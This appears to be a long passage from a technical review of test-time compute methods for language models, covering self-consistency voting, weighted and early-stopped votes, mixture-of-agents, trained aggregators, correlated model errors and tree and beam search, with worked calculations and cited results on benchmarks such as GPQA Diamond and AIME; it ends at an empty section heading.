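In a hypothetical example, a model has a 35% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. On the first question, its errors are spread over thirteen wrong answers, each with a 5% chance. On the second, one wrong answer has a 45% chance and the other errors are scattered. A vote over 100 samples is almost certain to be right on the first question, but it is right only about 13% of the time on the second, where a single attempt would do better.

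In practice, voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from 11 open-weight models. On one AIME 2025 problem, only 17 of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 answers were right, but no wrong answer was as common, so the vote picked the right one. On another, 14 of 85 were right and a wrong answer won.

Wrong votes can't spread across as many answers on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones. With four options, the right answer needs more than 25% of the votes to win, while a free-form answer can win with far less. On either kind of question, any answer with more than 50% wins.

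### Why more votes can lower a score

With two possible answers and five votes, a model that is right 60% of the time returns the right answer whenever at least three samples are right. The probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%.

If the model is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. On an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model scores 50% with either one attempt or five votes, because the gains and losses cancel.

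They don't cancel if the two kinds of question are at different distances from 50%. Suppose that the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest:

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% |
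| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Voting quickly raises accuracy on the easier questions to nearly 100%. Accuracy on the harder ones starts just below 50%, so it falls slowly and keeps falling long after the easier questions have stopped improving. The overall score therefore rises first and then falls. With success rates of 65% and 10%, it instead dips from 37.5% to 37.3% with three votes and then climbs towards 50% as more votes are added.

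Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in real data. They ran GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including GPQA. On 500 questions about whether evidence supports a claim, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. The model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. On a hard one, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. Having the model remove answers it judged incorrect before the vote didn't prevent the decline.

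For two-answer questions of two difficulties, they also derived the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions have success rate p₁, above 50%, and the rest have p₂, below 50%, then accuracy peaks at about

K* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))],

provided that accuracy rises before it falls. For the exam in the table, K* is 4.0, which fits the near-tie between three and five votes. On artificial questions, the formula always predicted the best number of votes, but those questions had exactly the two difficulties that it assumes. A real exam has many difficulties, and estimating them requires some questions with known answers.

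It would be better to vote only on the questions where voting helps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested whether that is possible on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, would have added 14 to 17 points over a single attempt. Cross-validation lowers that estimate, because some of the chosen numbers did best by luck. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to correctness, and without the key, rules based on agreement or on the entropy of the model's predictions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 votes.

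Those percentages make voting look worse than it is because they measure how many questions it helps or hurts, not how much it changes the score. If a model is right 10% of the time on each of six questions and 60% of the time on each of four others, unlimited voting makes it worse on the six but raises its overall score from 30% to 40%.

### What unlimited voting gains on GPQA Diamond

Komiyama and colleagues estimated the score that each model would reach with unlimited votes by checking whether its most common answer to each question, out of 80 samples, was right. Some of these estimates could be slightly off, since 80 samples can't always show which of several nearly tied answers the model gives most often. They also dropped answers that their program couldn't extract, which helped some of the weaker models.

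| Model | One attempt | Unlimited votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 72.2% | 8.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 65.8% | 72.7% | 6.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 58.4% | 62.6% | 4.2 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 67.0% | 70.7% | 3.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 72.0% | 73.2% | 1.2 |

Voting helps some models much more than others with similar single-attempt scores, so those scores are a poor predictor of the gain. GPT-OSS-20B scores below EXAONE-Deep-32B on a single attempt but three points above it with voting.

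Voting raised accuracy more on AIME 2025, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000, than on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-20B went from 74.4% to 90.0% on AIME, and Phi-4-reasoning from 64.3% to 83.3%. One likely reason is that wrong answers on AIME can be spread over hundreds of values, while each GPQA Diamond question has only three wrong options.

Even with few samples, the right answer is often among them but loses the vote. In a separate test with five samples per question from GPT-OSS-20B, at least one sample was right on 86% of the GPQA Diamond questions, but the vote was right on only 70%. This gap exaggerates what better selection could recover, since five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time.

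### Stopping early

On many questions, the first few samples agree and more votes would rarely change the result. A system can stop sampling there and use the saved compute on questions where the samples disagree.

Komiyama and colleagues decide when to stop with a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes so far support the claim that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. After each sample, they calculate the probability P that this claim is true, leaving some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. The Bayes factor is approximately

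s × P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers seen so far. Sampling stops when this passes a threshold or the number of samples reaches a fixed maximum. With their settings, three identical answers give a Bayes factor of about 89, while a two-to-one split gives about 4. A threshold of 50 would stop the first question after three samples and continue with the second.

The number of samples needed to confirm which answer is most common grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in probability between the two most common answers. A lead of 5 percentage points therefore takes about four times as many samples to confirm as a lead of 10.

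On MATH-500, stopping early let GPT-OSS-20B match a fixed vote of 10 samples with an average of 3, and a fixed vote of 100 with about 10. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because the questions that stopped early tended to have short solutions. Stopping early also used fewer samples than fixed voting on GPQA Diamond. However, samples that could have run in parallel must wait for earlier ones, unless the system draws them in small batches.

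Stopping early reduces the number of samples a vote uses but doesn't make it more accurate. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the system will stop after three samples and return that answer.

### Voting across models

The samples can also come from several models. If model i supplies a share wᵢ of the votes and gives answer j with probability pᵢⱼ, then with unlimited votes the winner is the answer with the largest Σ wᵢpᵢⱼ. Two models can correct each other when they make different mistakes. On the AIME problem that GPT-OSS-20B got right in 14 of 85 samples, Phi-4-reasoning was right in 48 of 160, which made the right answer its most common answer. With unlimited votes, a mixture that takes 70% of its votes from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning solves 93.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 90.0% and 83.3% for the two models alone.

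The best weights, meaning each model's share of the votes, make the right answer win on as many questions as possible. For each question, the weights that achieve this form a region with flat sides, and the best weights lie where the most regions overlap. Komiyama and colleagues find them with a mixed-integer linear program. With five models on GPQA Diamond, it gave 41% of the votes to Qwen3-30B, 27% to Phi-4-reasoning, 26% to GPT-OSS-20B and about 5% to the other two combined. The mixture beat each model on its own once it had at least five votes.

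That result is optimistic because the optimisation used the answer key of the exam it was tested on. A fairer test fitted the weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. Across 165 combinations of three models, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 (64%) and did worse in the other 36%.

### Giving some votes more weight

In weighted voting, each sample has a weight, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. If three samples give B with a weight of 0.4 each and two give A with a weight of 0.8 each, A wins by 1.6 to 1.2. The weight can be a verifier's score, but much recent work uses signals from the samples themselves, which avoids running a second model.

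Weighting votes helps only if right samples tend to get higher weights than wrong ones *on the same question*. With two possible answers and unlimited samples, the right answer wins if it has more than 1/(1 + r) of the samples, where r is the average weight of right samples divided by that of wrong ones. At r = 1.2, the threshold falls from 50% to about 45%, so slightly informative weights fix only questions that an unweighted vote narrowly gets wrong.

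The original self-consistency experiments tested weighting each sample's vote by the probability the model assigned to its text. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 74.4% from plain voting, because the weights were all similar. Without the adjustment, it scored 59.9%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looked for a more informative signal. At each token, they take the model's k most probable next tokens and calculate

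C = −(1/k) × Σ log(probability).

C is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% give C = 1.20, while 50% and 50% give 0.69. Averaging C over a whole chain of thought can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. They therefore also tried averaging over only the last 2,048 tokens, or over the least confident passages. They could also discard all but the most confident samples before the weighted vote.

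These are their GPQA Diamond results with 512 samples per question:

| Model | Plain vote | Weighted by average confidence | Top 10%, judged by the last 2,048 tokens | Top 10%, judged by the least confident passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.2% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 63.8% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

Weighting alone changed almost nothing. Keeping only the most confident 10% of samples helped or hurt depending on how confidence was measured, and the largest gain, 1.9 points, amounts to only about four questions. The effects were larger on maths competitions. Keeping the top 10% by average confidence raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 84.3% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT competition, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such drops to questions where the model is confidently wrong.

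The token savings are more convincing. An online version completes 16 samples, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and abandons any later sample whose confidence falls below it. On GPQA Diamond, this cut DeepSeek-8B's token use by 52% and scored 71.7%, compared with 72.5% for the plain vote. Qwen3-32B used 23% fewer tokens and scored 73.0%, slightly above its plain vote. The full vote uses a lot of tokens, about 5 million per question for DeepSeek-8B.

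*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines a rescue as a change from a wrong majority answer to a right one, and a regression as a change from right to wrong. A method that rarely changes the majority answer can't gain much, but frequent changes can cause many regressions while the overall score barely moves, because rescues offset them.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that confidence weights rarely change the result. It tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. When weighting did change the answer, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time. The statistical correction for running 280 tests is strict, so the study could have missed small gains. Still, its findings agree with the GPQA Diamond results above, where weights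 without filtering made no practical difference.

### Testing whether an answer comes back

A more promising signal comes from rerunning part of the reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. Right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. If there were only two possible answers, weighting votes by how often their answers reappear would let the right answer win with just over 25% of the initial votes.

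If the first and second attempts give the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each answer gets a smaller vote, set at an eighth in the version that worked best on the hardest problems. Because the second attempt's answer counts even when it differs from the first, it can introduce a correct answer that none of the original samples contained.

On the same problems, a randomly chosen right sample scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. When samples were scored by their confidence over the last part of the chain of thought, the figure was 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

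The main benefit of prefix consistency is that it uses fewer tokens. GPT-OSS-120B scored 34% on these problems with one attempt and 50% with a very large vote. Plain voting took 45,000 tokens per question to get three-quarters of that gain, 107,000 to get 90%, and 2.5 million to get 99%. Prefix consistency got 99% of the gain with about a twentieth as many tokens as plain voting, including those spent on rewriting. Across 20 model-exam pairs, the median reduction in tokens was a factor of 4.6.

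Prefix consistency isn't always the better choice. It used more tokens than plain voting on AIME 2025 with Nemotron3-30B, which was already right 90% of the time, while a simple early-stopping rule used about a fifth as many. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining prefix consistency with early stopping but leave that for future work. Prefix consistency also requires restarting the model in the middle of its reasoning, which many commercial services don't allow.

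### Learning how to weigh the evidence

Instead of relying on one signal, a system can learn to combine several. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on five features of each candidate answer:

- its length
- its number of votes relative to the leader
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any reasoning step strays far from the rest of its chain of thought
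- how often samples with that answer pass through similar intermediate steps

With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the ranking model did better with 18 samples than plain voting with 99. With 99 samples each, its accuracy was 6.8% higher than voting's on PopQA, 8.0% higher on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and 3.6% higher on MATH-500. These are relative improvements, so an 8% gain would raise a score of 30% to 32.4%.

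The larger gains came on questions with free-text answers. As with the embedding method, the gains would probably be smaller on multiple-choice exams such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The ranking model also needs training questions with known answers, which plain voting doesn't.

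## What does mixture-of-agents add to a vote?

A vote ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so three samples that make the same mistake outvote two with a careful derivation. The aggregator in mixture-of-agents reads any reasoning included in the answers, so it can follow a good argument that only one sample made, though it can also follow a bad one.

### How the layers work

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the method, which needs no training. In the first layer, n proposers answer the question independently. In the next layer, each of n calls receives the question and all n answers from the previous layer, then writes an improved answer. The last layer is a single aggregator call. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them.

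With L layers there are n calls in each of the first L − 1 layers and one in the last, which makes n(L − 1) + 1. Six proposers therefore need 7 calls with two layers and 13 with three. The input grows faster than the number of calls, because every call after the first layer reads n answers. If the question has q tokens and each answer has a, the total input is

nq + [n(L − 2) + 1] × (q + na).

For a 500-token question and 4,000-token answers, a mixture of six proposers and two layers generates 28,000 tokens and processes 27,500 as input. A third layer raises those totals to 52,000 generated and 174,500 processed. The longest input to any single call is 24,500 tokens in both cases, so adding layers doesn't strain the context window, but adding proposers does. The user sees nothing until the last layer starts.

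In mixture-of-agents, an aggregator draws its answer from p(y | x, y₁, …, yₙ), which depends on the text of the proposals. Some papers describe mixture-of-agents as a weighted average of the models' output distributions, Σ wᵢpᵢ(y | x), but that is a different method, and with unlimited samples it amounts to the vote across models described earlier. If one model gives the right answer 10% of the time and another 20%, every weighted average gives it between 10% and 20% of the time, while an aggregator might give it 90% of the time after reading a convincing derivation. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2026) treats a vote as a special case of an aggregator, one that looks only at the final answers and returns the most common.

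### A rescue and a regression

Suppose five samples answer a question about the pH of a 10⁻⁸ molar solution of hydrochloric acid. Three take the negative logarithm of 10⁻⁸ and answer 8. The other two answer 6.98, and one of them explains that water alone supplies about 10⁻⁷ moles of hydrogen ions per litre, so adding a trace of acid can't make it alkaline. A vote returns 8, but an aggregator that reads the explanation can check it and return 6.98.

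Now suppose the question is what happens to the water level in a small pool when someone in a boat drops a stone overboard. Of five sampled answers, three are one line long and correctly state that the level falls. The other two are long arguments from Archimedes' principle that the level doesn't change, because the stone displaces the same amount of water in the boat as on the bottom. This is wrong because the stone displaces its own weight of water in the boat but only its own volume on the bottom, which is less. A vote returns the right answer, but an aggregator that favours the most detailed argument returns the wrong one.

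Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how good the vote already is. Let v be the share of questions that the vote gets right. If the aggregator corrects a share r of the vote's wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, it scores

v(1 − s) + (1 − v)r,

which beats the vote only if r/s is greater than v/(1 − v). When the vote scores 50%, r only has to be larger than s. At 70% it has to be 2.3 times as large, and at 90% nine times. An aggregator that helps on HLE could easily do harm on GPQA Diamond.

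### The first results

The original evidence is mostly about chat. Wang and colleagues' main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares replies to 805 chatbot-style instructions with GPT-4's replies. After a correction for length, six open-weight models in three layers won 65.1% of their comparisons, and GPT-4o won 57.5%. These models are long out of date. The bigger problem is that merging six replies can win a chat comparison by making the answer more complete, but an exam gives no credit for completeness.

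Their one test with an answer key was MATH, the set of competition problems. All six models were proposers, and the final aggregator varied:

| Aggregator | Alone | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 28.2% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| dbrx | 31.4% | 45.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 50.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
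| WizardLM-8x22B | 54.4% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

Mixtral's score nearly doubled, but it was given solutions from much better models. WizardLM, the best of the six models, scored 54.4% alone, so the combined system gained at most 4 points over it, and scored lower than WizardLM when dbrx was the aggregator. The table doesn't include a vote over the same six solutions, so it can't show whether having a model read them works better than voting.

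Wang and colleagues found that writing a new reply worked much better on AlpacaEval than having a model pick one of the six proposals. They also found that good proposers aren't always good aggregators. WizardLM was the best proposer of the six models but a worse aggregator than both Qwen models.

### Six models, or one model six times?

The original paper recommended using different models as proposers. With two layers, six different proposers scored 61.3% on AlpacaEval, while six samples from a single model scored 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, suspected that the single model had been a poor choice. They drew all six samples from WizardLM, an approach they called Self-MoA, and kept the same aggregator. This scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mix. In the original paper, the single-model score of 56.7% matches the one listed for Qwen1.5-110B as a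 proposer, and the score listed for WizardLM was 63.8%, already higher than the mix.

Li and colleagues then ran three tests with answer keys: MMLU-redux, a corrected set of 3,000 questions from the original MMLU; CRUX, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short programs; and MATH. They used three small models, each the best of the three on one test, and tried 13 ways of dividing six proposer slots among them. Self-MoA gave all six slots to the best model for each test.

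| System | MMLU-redux | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Highest score by any of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, same aggregator as the mixes | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best model also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mix scored lower than a single attempt by the best model. But on MMLU-redux, the test most like GPQA or MMLU-Pro, Self-MoA beat the best mix by about three questions out of 3,000, which is a tie. Self-MoA also had an advantage because its model was chosen separately for each test. When it used the same model for all three, two of the mixes beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points on average.

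Li and colleagues separated the effects of quality and diversity by fitting a linear regression to over 70 sets of proposers. They measured quality as the proposers' average accuracy, and diversity as roughly the number of distinct outputs among the six. Raising quality by one standard deviation added 2.6 points on MMLU-redux, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH, while the same increase in diversity added 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Replacing a good proposer with a worse but different one therefore usually lowers accuracy.

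Li and colleagues also tested two models of almost equal ability, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4% on MMLU-redux) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%), with Qwen as the aggregator. Six Qwen proposers gave 69.0%, three of each gave 70.7%, and six Llama proposers gave 71.3%. They count this as another win for Self-MoA, but the winning system still used two models, and Qwen did better aggregating Llama's answers than its own. Some of the value of a second model may come from using it to check the first model's answers.

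More samples don't reliably improve Self-MoA's accuracy. A sequential version can handle any number of answers by combining a few at a time and carrying its best synthesis forward, but its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell between 6 and 30 samples. After 30 Qwen samples, adding Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

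Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that merging beat voting on MMLU-Pro, 71.4% to 68.7%, when both used the same model.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using several models is most useful when they fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a separate set of four-option questions with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

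Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Combining the best models from several companies may therefore help less than hoped. The figures somewhat overstate the problem, because when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake.

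Large groups of models also make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

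Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal states, pairing across families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. The formula shows how a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of a lower ρ. If both models err 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 cuts this to 8.2%, but if the partner from the other family errs 26% of the time, the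 rate is back at 9.8%. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off between quality and diversity in their regression.

Diversity seems to help when models are about equally good. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated samples of the best model with single answers from six models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models. By a standard approximation, n answers with correlation ρ hold as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine samples of one model are worth about 1.2 independent answers and nine different models about 2.1. With three answers each, the different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than the repeated samples. But when Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, regardless of quality, a vote on MMLU-Pro scored on average about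 10 points below the best member of the group.

No vote can be right on a question that every model gets wrong, so Chen also measured how often that happens. On multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions, but 52 blind guessers would achieve that too. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers. On 10 of these questions every model was wrong, so no vote could score above 87.3%, though an aggregator could by writing its own answer.

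### Training a model to aggregate

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to merge solutions. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to teach this to Qwen3-1.7B. The model read eight solutions to a maths problem and received a reward if its own final answer was correct. Their results with the trained model, AggLM, include these:

| Solutions written by | Competition | One attempt | Vote over 8 | Untrained aggregator | AggLM |
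|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harvard-MIT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harvard-MIT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% |

Without training, aggregation did about as well as voting. With training, it beat voting by 4 to 5 points in three rows but by only 1 point where voting already scored 78.7%, which fits the r/s condition above. AggLM helped most when even the most common answer had few votes.

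AggLM did best when most, but not all, of its training examples were sets of answers where the majority was wrong. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 when trained on two such sets for every one with a correct majority. It scored 46.1% when trained only on sets with a wrong majority, and 46.7% when trained on every available set, most of which had a correct majority. Presumably, training only on wrong majorities taught the model to reject the majority answer too often, while training on every set taught it mostly to follow the majority.

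*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) repeats the merging many times with one model. The model writes 16 solutions, and in each later round it writes 16 new ones, each after reading four randomly chosen solutions from the previous round. Reading only four keeps the input short and stops the solutions from becoming alike too quickly. With Qwen3-4B and ten rounds, this method scored higher than a vote with the same number of calls on AIME 2025 (73.2% to 68.3%) and on the Harvard-MIT competition (47.6% to 35.0%).

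On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice exam, one attempt scored 41.9%, a single round of merging 45.9%, the full ten rounds 47.4% and the vote 48.2%. The vote led the full method by only eight questions out of 1,000 in a single run, so ten rounds of merging showed no gain over counting answers. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the vote's strength on this exam to the multiple-choice format. On maths, they found that accuracy climbed towards the coverage of the current solutions and levelled off there. The method therefore seems mainly to spread right answers that are already present rather than find new ones.

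Reinforcement learning on single attempts, which is meant to improve problem solving, made recursive merging worse on four of five tests. Adding examples of merging to the training reversed the decline on most of them.

The most relevant result for expert exams comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to merge attempts at maths and programming problems, leaving out problems where too many of the attempts were right, so that it couldn't succeed just by following the majority. Only the conclusion of each attempt goes on to the next round. They tested it on HLE's text-only questions:

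| System | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training, one attempt | 9.3% | 35,000 |
| 4 attempts, then a merge | 13.0% | 196,000 |
| 16 attempts, then a merge | 14.6% | 694,000 |
| 32 attempts, 4 merges, then a final merge | 16.0% | 1,451,000 |

The score rises at each step, on an exam where guessing gains little. But it took 41 times as many tokens to gain 6.7 points, and GPT-5 scored 26.0% with 14,000 tokens. The first row is also an earlier version of the model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. There is no vote to compare with on HLE, but on the 2025 Harvard-MIT competition, voting stalled at about 85% however many samples it used, while PaCoRe reached 94.5% with a seventh of the tokens the largest vote used.

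Hu and colleagues also found that as training went on, the model more often gave a right answer when every attempt it read was wrong. This doesn't prove that the model built the answer from the failed attempts, because a model that ignored them and started again would sometimes succeed too. They found that before the training, models often did ignore the attempts on programming problems.

AggLM and PaCoRe train the merging step, but the model that writes the attempts doesn't learn to make them useful to an aggregator. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains both parts together. It rewards a group of attempts for containing at least one right answer, and the aggregator for getting the final answer right. Hamid and colleagues reward only the final answer. Each attempt gets credit according to how well the aggregator does with the groups that include it. If the aggregator succeeds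 with 40% of all groups but 60% of those that contain a particular attempt, that attempt earns positive credit even if its own answer was wrong. It may have contained a useful step. On maths, this method scored up to 15% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning when both used several attempts and an aggregator.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes building recursive merging into a model's general training. The method gives the aggregator the last part of each chain of thought instead of just the conclusion, so the aggregator has some reasoning to check.

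## Does tree search find answers that independent attempts miss?

Each independent attempt starts from scratch, so correct steps in failed attempts are lost. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only 22%. If the system could reliably check each step, it could retry that step until it was right, which would take 3.3 tries on average. It would then reach a full solution after about 17 steps on average, compared with the 500 steps in 100 complete attempts. Tree search is meant to capture some of this saving, and how much it captures depends on how accurately it evaluates unfinished solutions.

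### How the search works

In Monte Carlo tree search on text, the root of the tree is the question and every other node is a partial solution. Each round, or simulation, has four stages:

1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the system moves to the most promising child at each level until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expand.** The model writes several possible next steps from that node, and each becomes a new child.
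3. **Evaluate.** The model continues from a new child to a final answer, which a verifier scores. Some versions skip this and score the partial solution directly.
4. **Update.** The system adds the score to the running average of every node on the path back to the root, and adds one to each node's visit count.

The usual selection rule picks the child with the highest value of

mean score + c × √(ln(parent visits) / child visits).

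The first term favours branches that have done well. The second is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. With c = 1 and a parent that has ten visits, three children might look like this:

| Child | Mean score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

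The search tries C next, even though it looks the weakest, because one bad result is little evidence. If the new attempt scores 0, C's total falls to about 1.19 and the search tries B in the next round. With c = 0.1, the totals for A, B and C would have been 0.56, 0.49 and 0.35, and the search would have stayed with A.

A child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so every child gets one try before the rule compares any of them. If the model writes eight possible first steps, the first eight rounds try each of them once, and the scores influence the search only from the ninth round. Trying eight second steps under each first step takes another 64 rounds. With only two simulations, as in the HLE comparison in the next section, tree search makes two attempts without using a score to decide where to look, so it hardly differs from best-of-2.

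### What a board game supplies and an exam question doesn't

Monte Carlo tree search became famous through Go programs, and it suits games better than exams partly because games have far fewer possible moves at each step. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a 50-token step drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could be any of 10²⁵⁰ texts. Systems therefore have the model write a handful of candidate steps, so the search explores only what the model was fairly likely to write anyway. If a biology question depends on a fact that the model doesn't know, probably none of the branches will contain that fact.

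Someone also has to decide where one step of an argument ends, whereas the rules of a game define what a move is. *DeepSearch* (2025), a system that uses tree search during training, tried fixed lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens and did best with 256. Longer steps gave a narrower tree that was less likely to contain a correct path. Liu and colleagues describe other systems that score every token, merge neighbouring steps, or divide the text according to the model's confidence, but none of these methods is obviously right for a question about contract law.

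The hardest part of Go search to replace is the score. A Go program can play a game to the end and use the rules to determine who won. An attempt at an exam question ends in an unmarked answer, so the search needs a verifier even for finished solutions, and partial solutions are harder to judge. In the five-step example, suppose the verifier accepts every right step but also 30% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 59% of the time, and all five are right 7% of the time, which is 29 times the rate for an unguided attempt. Most searches would still end in a wrong solution, so the system would have to run the search repeatedly and then choose among the results, which is the same problem that best-of-N has.

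### Beam search

Beam search is a simpler way to explore partial solutions. At each step, it extends each one it has kept in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps a fixed number of the best. With four partial solutions and six extensions of each, it scores 24 candidates per step and discards 20.

Beam search never returns to the 20 extensions it discards, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can go back to a neglected branch when the one it preferred turns out to score poorly. If the right partial solution has a 95% chance of surviving each cut, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. But beam search can generate all 24 extensions in parallel, and it needs only as many rounds as the solution has steps.

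*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared best-of-N, beam search and a variant of beam search that runs several separate searches to keep the solutions diverse. The best method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

Beam search can also run without a verifier by keeping the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested this version on AIME and GPQA Diamond with eight open-weight models. Wider beams never helped. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply once the beam held more than two partial solutions, and even the models that were best at long reasoning stayed level or declined. This is evidence against using probability as the score, and it is consistent with the failure of probability-weighted voting in the original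 self-consistency experiments. It is little evidence about beam search guided by a good reward model.

### Training a model to score steps

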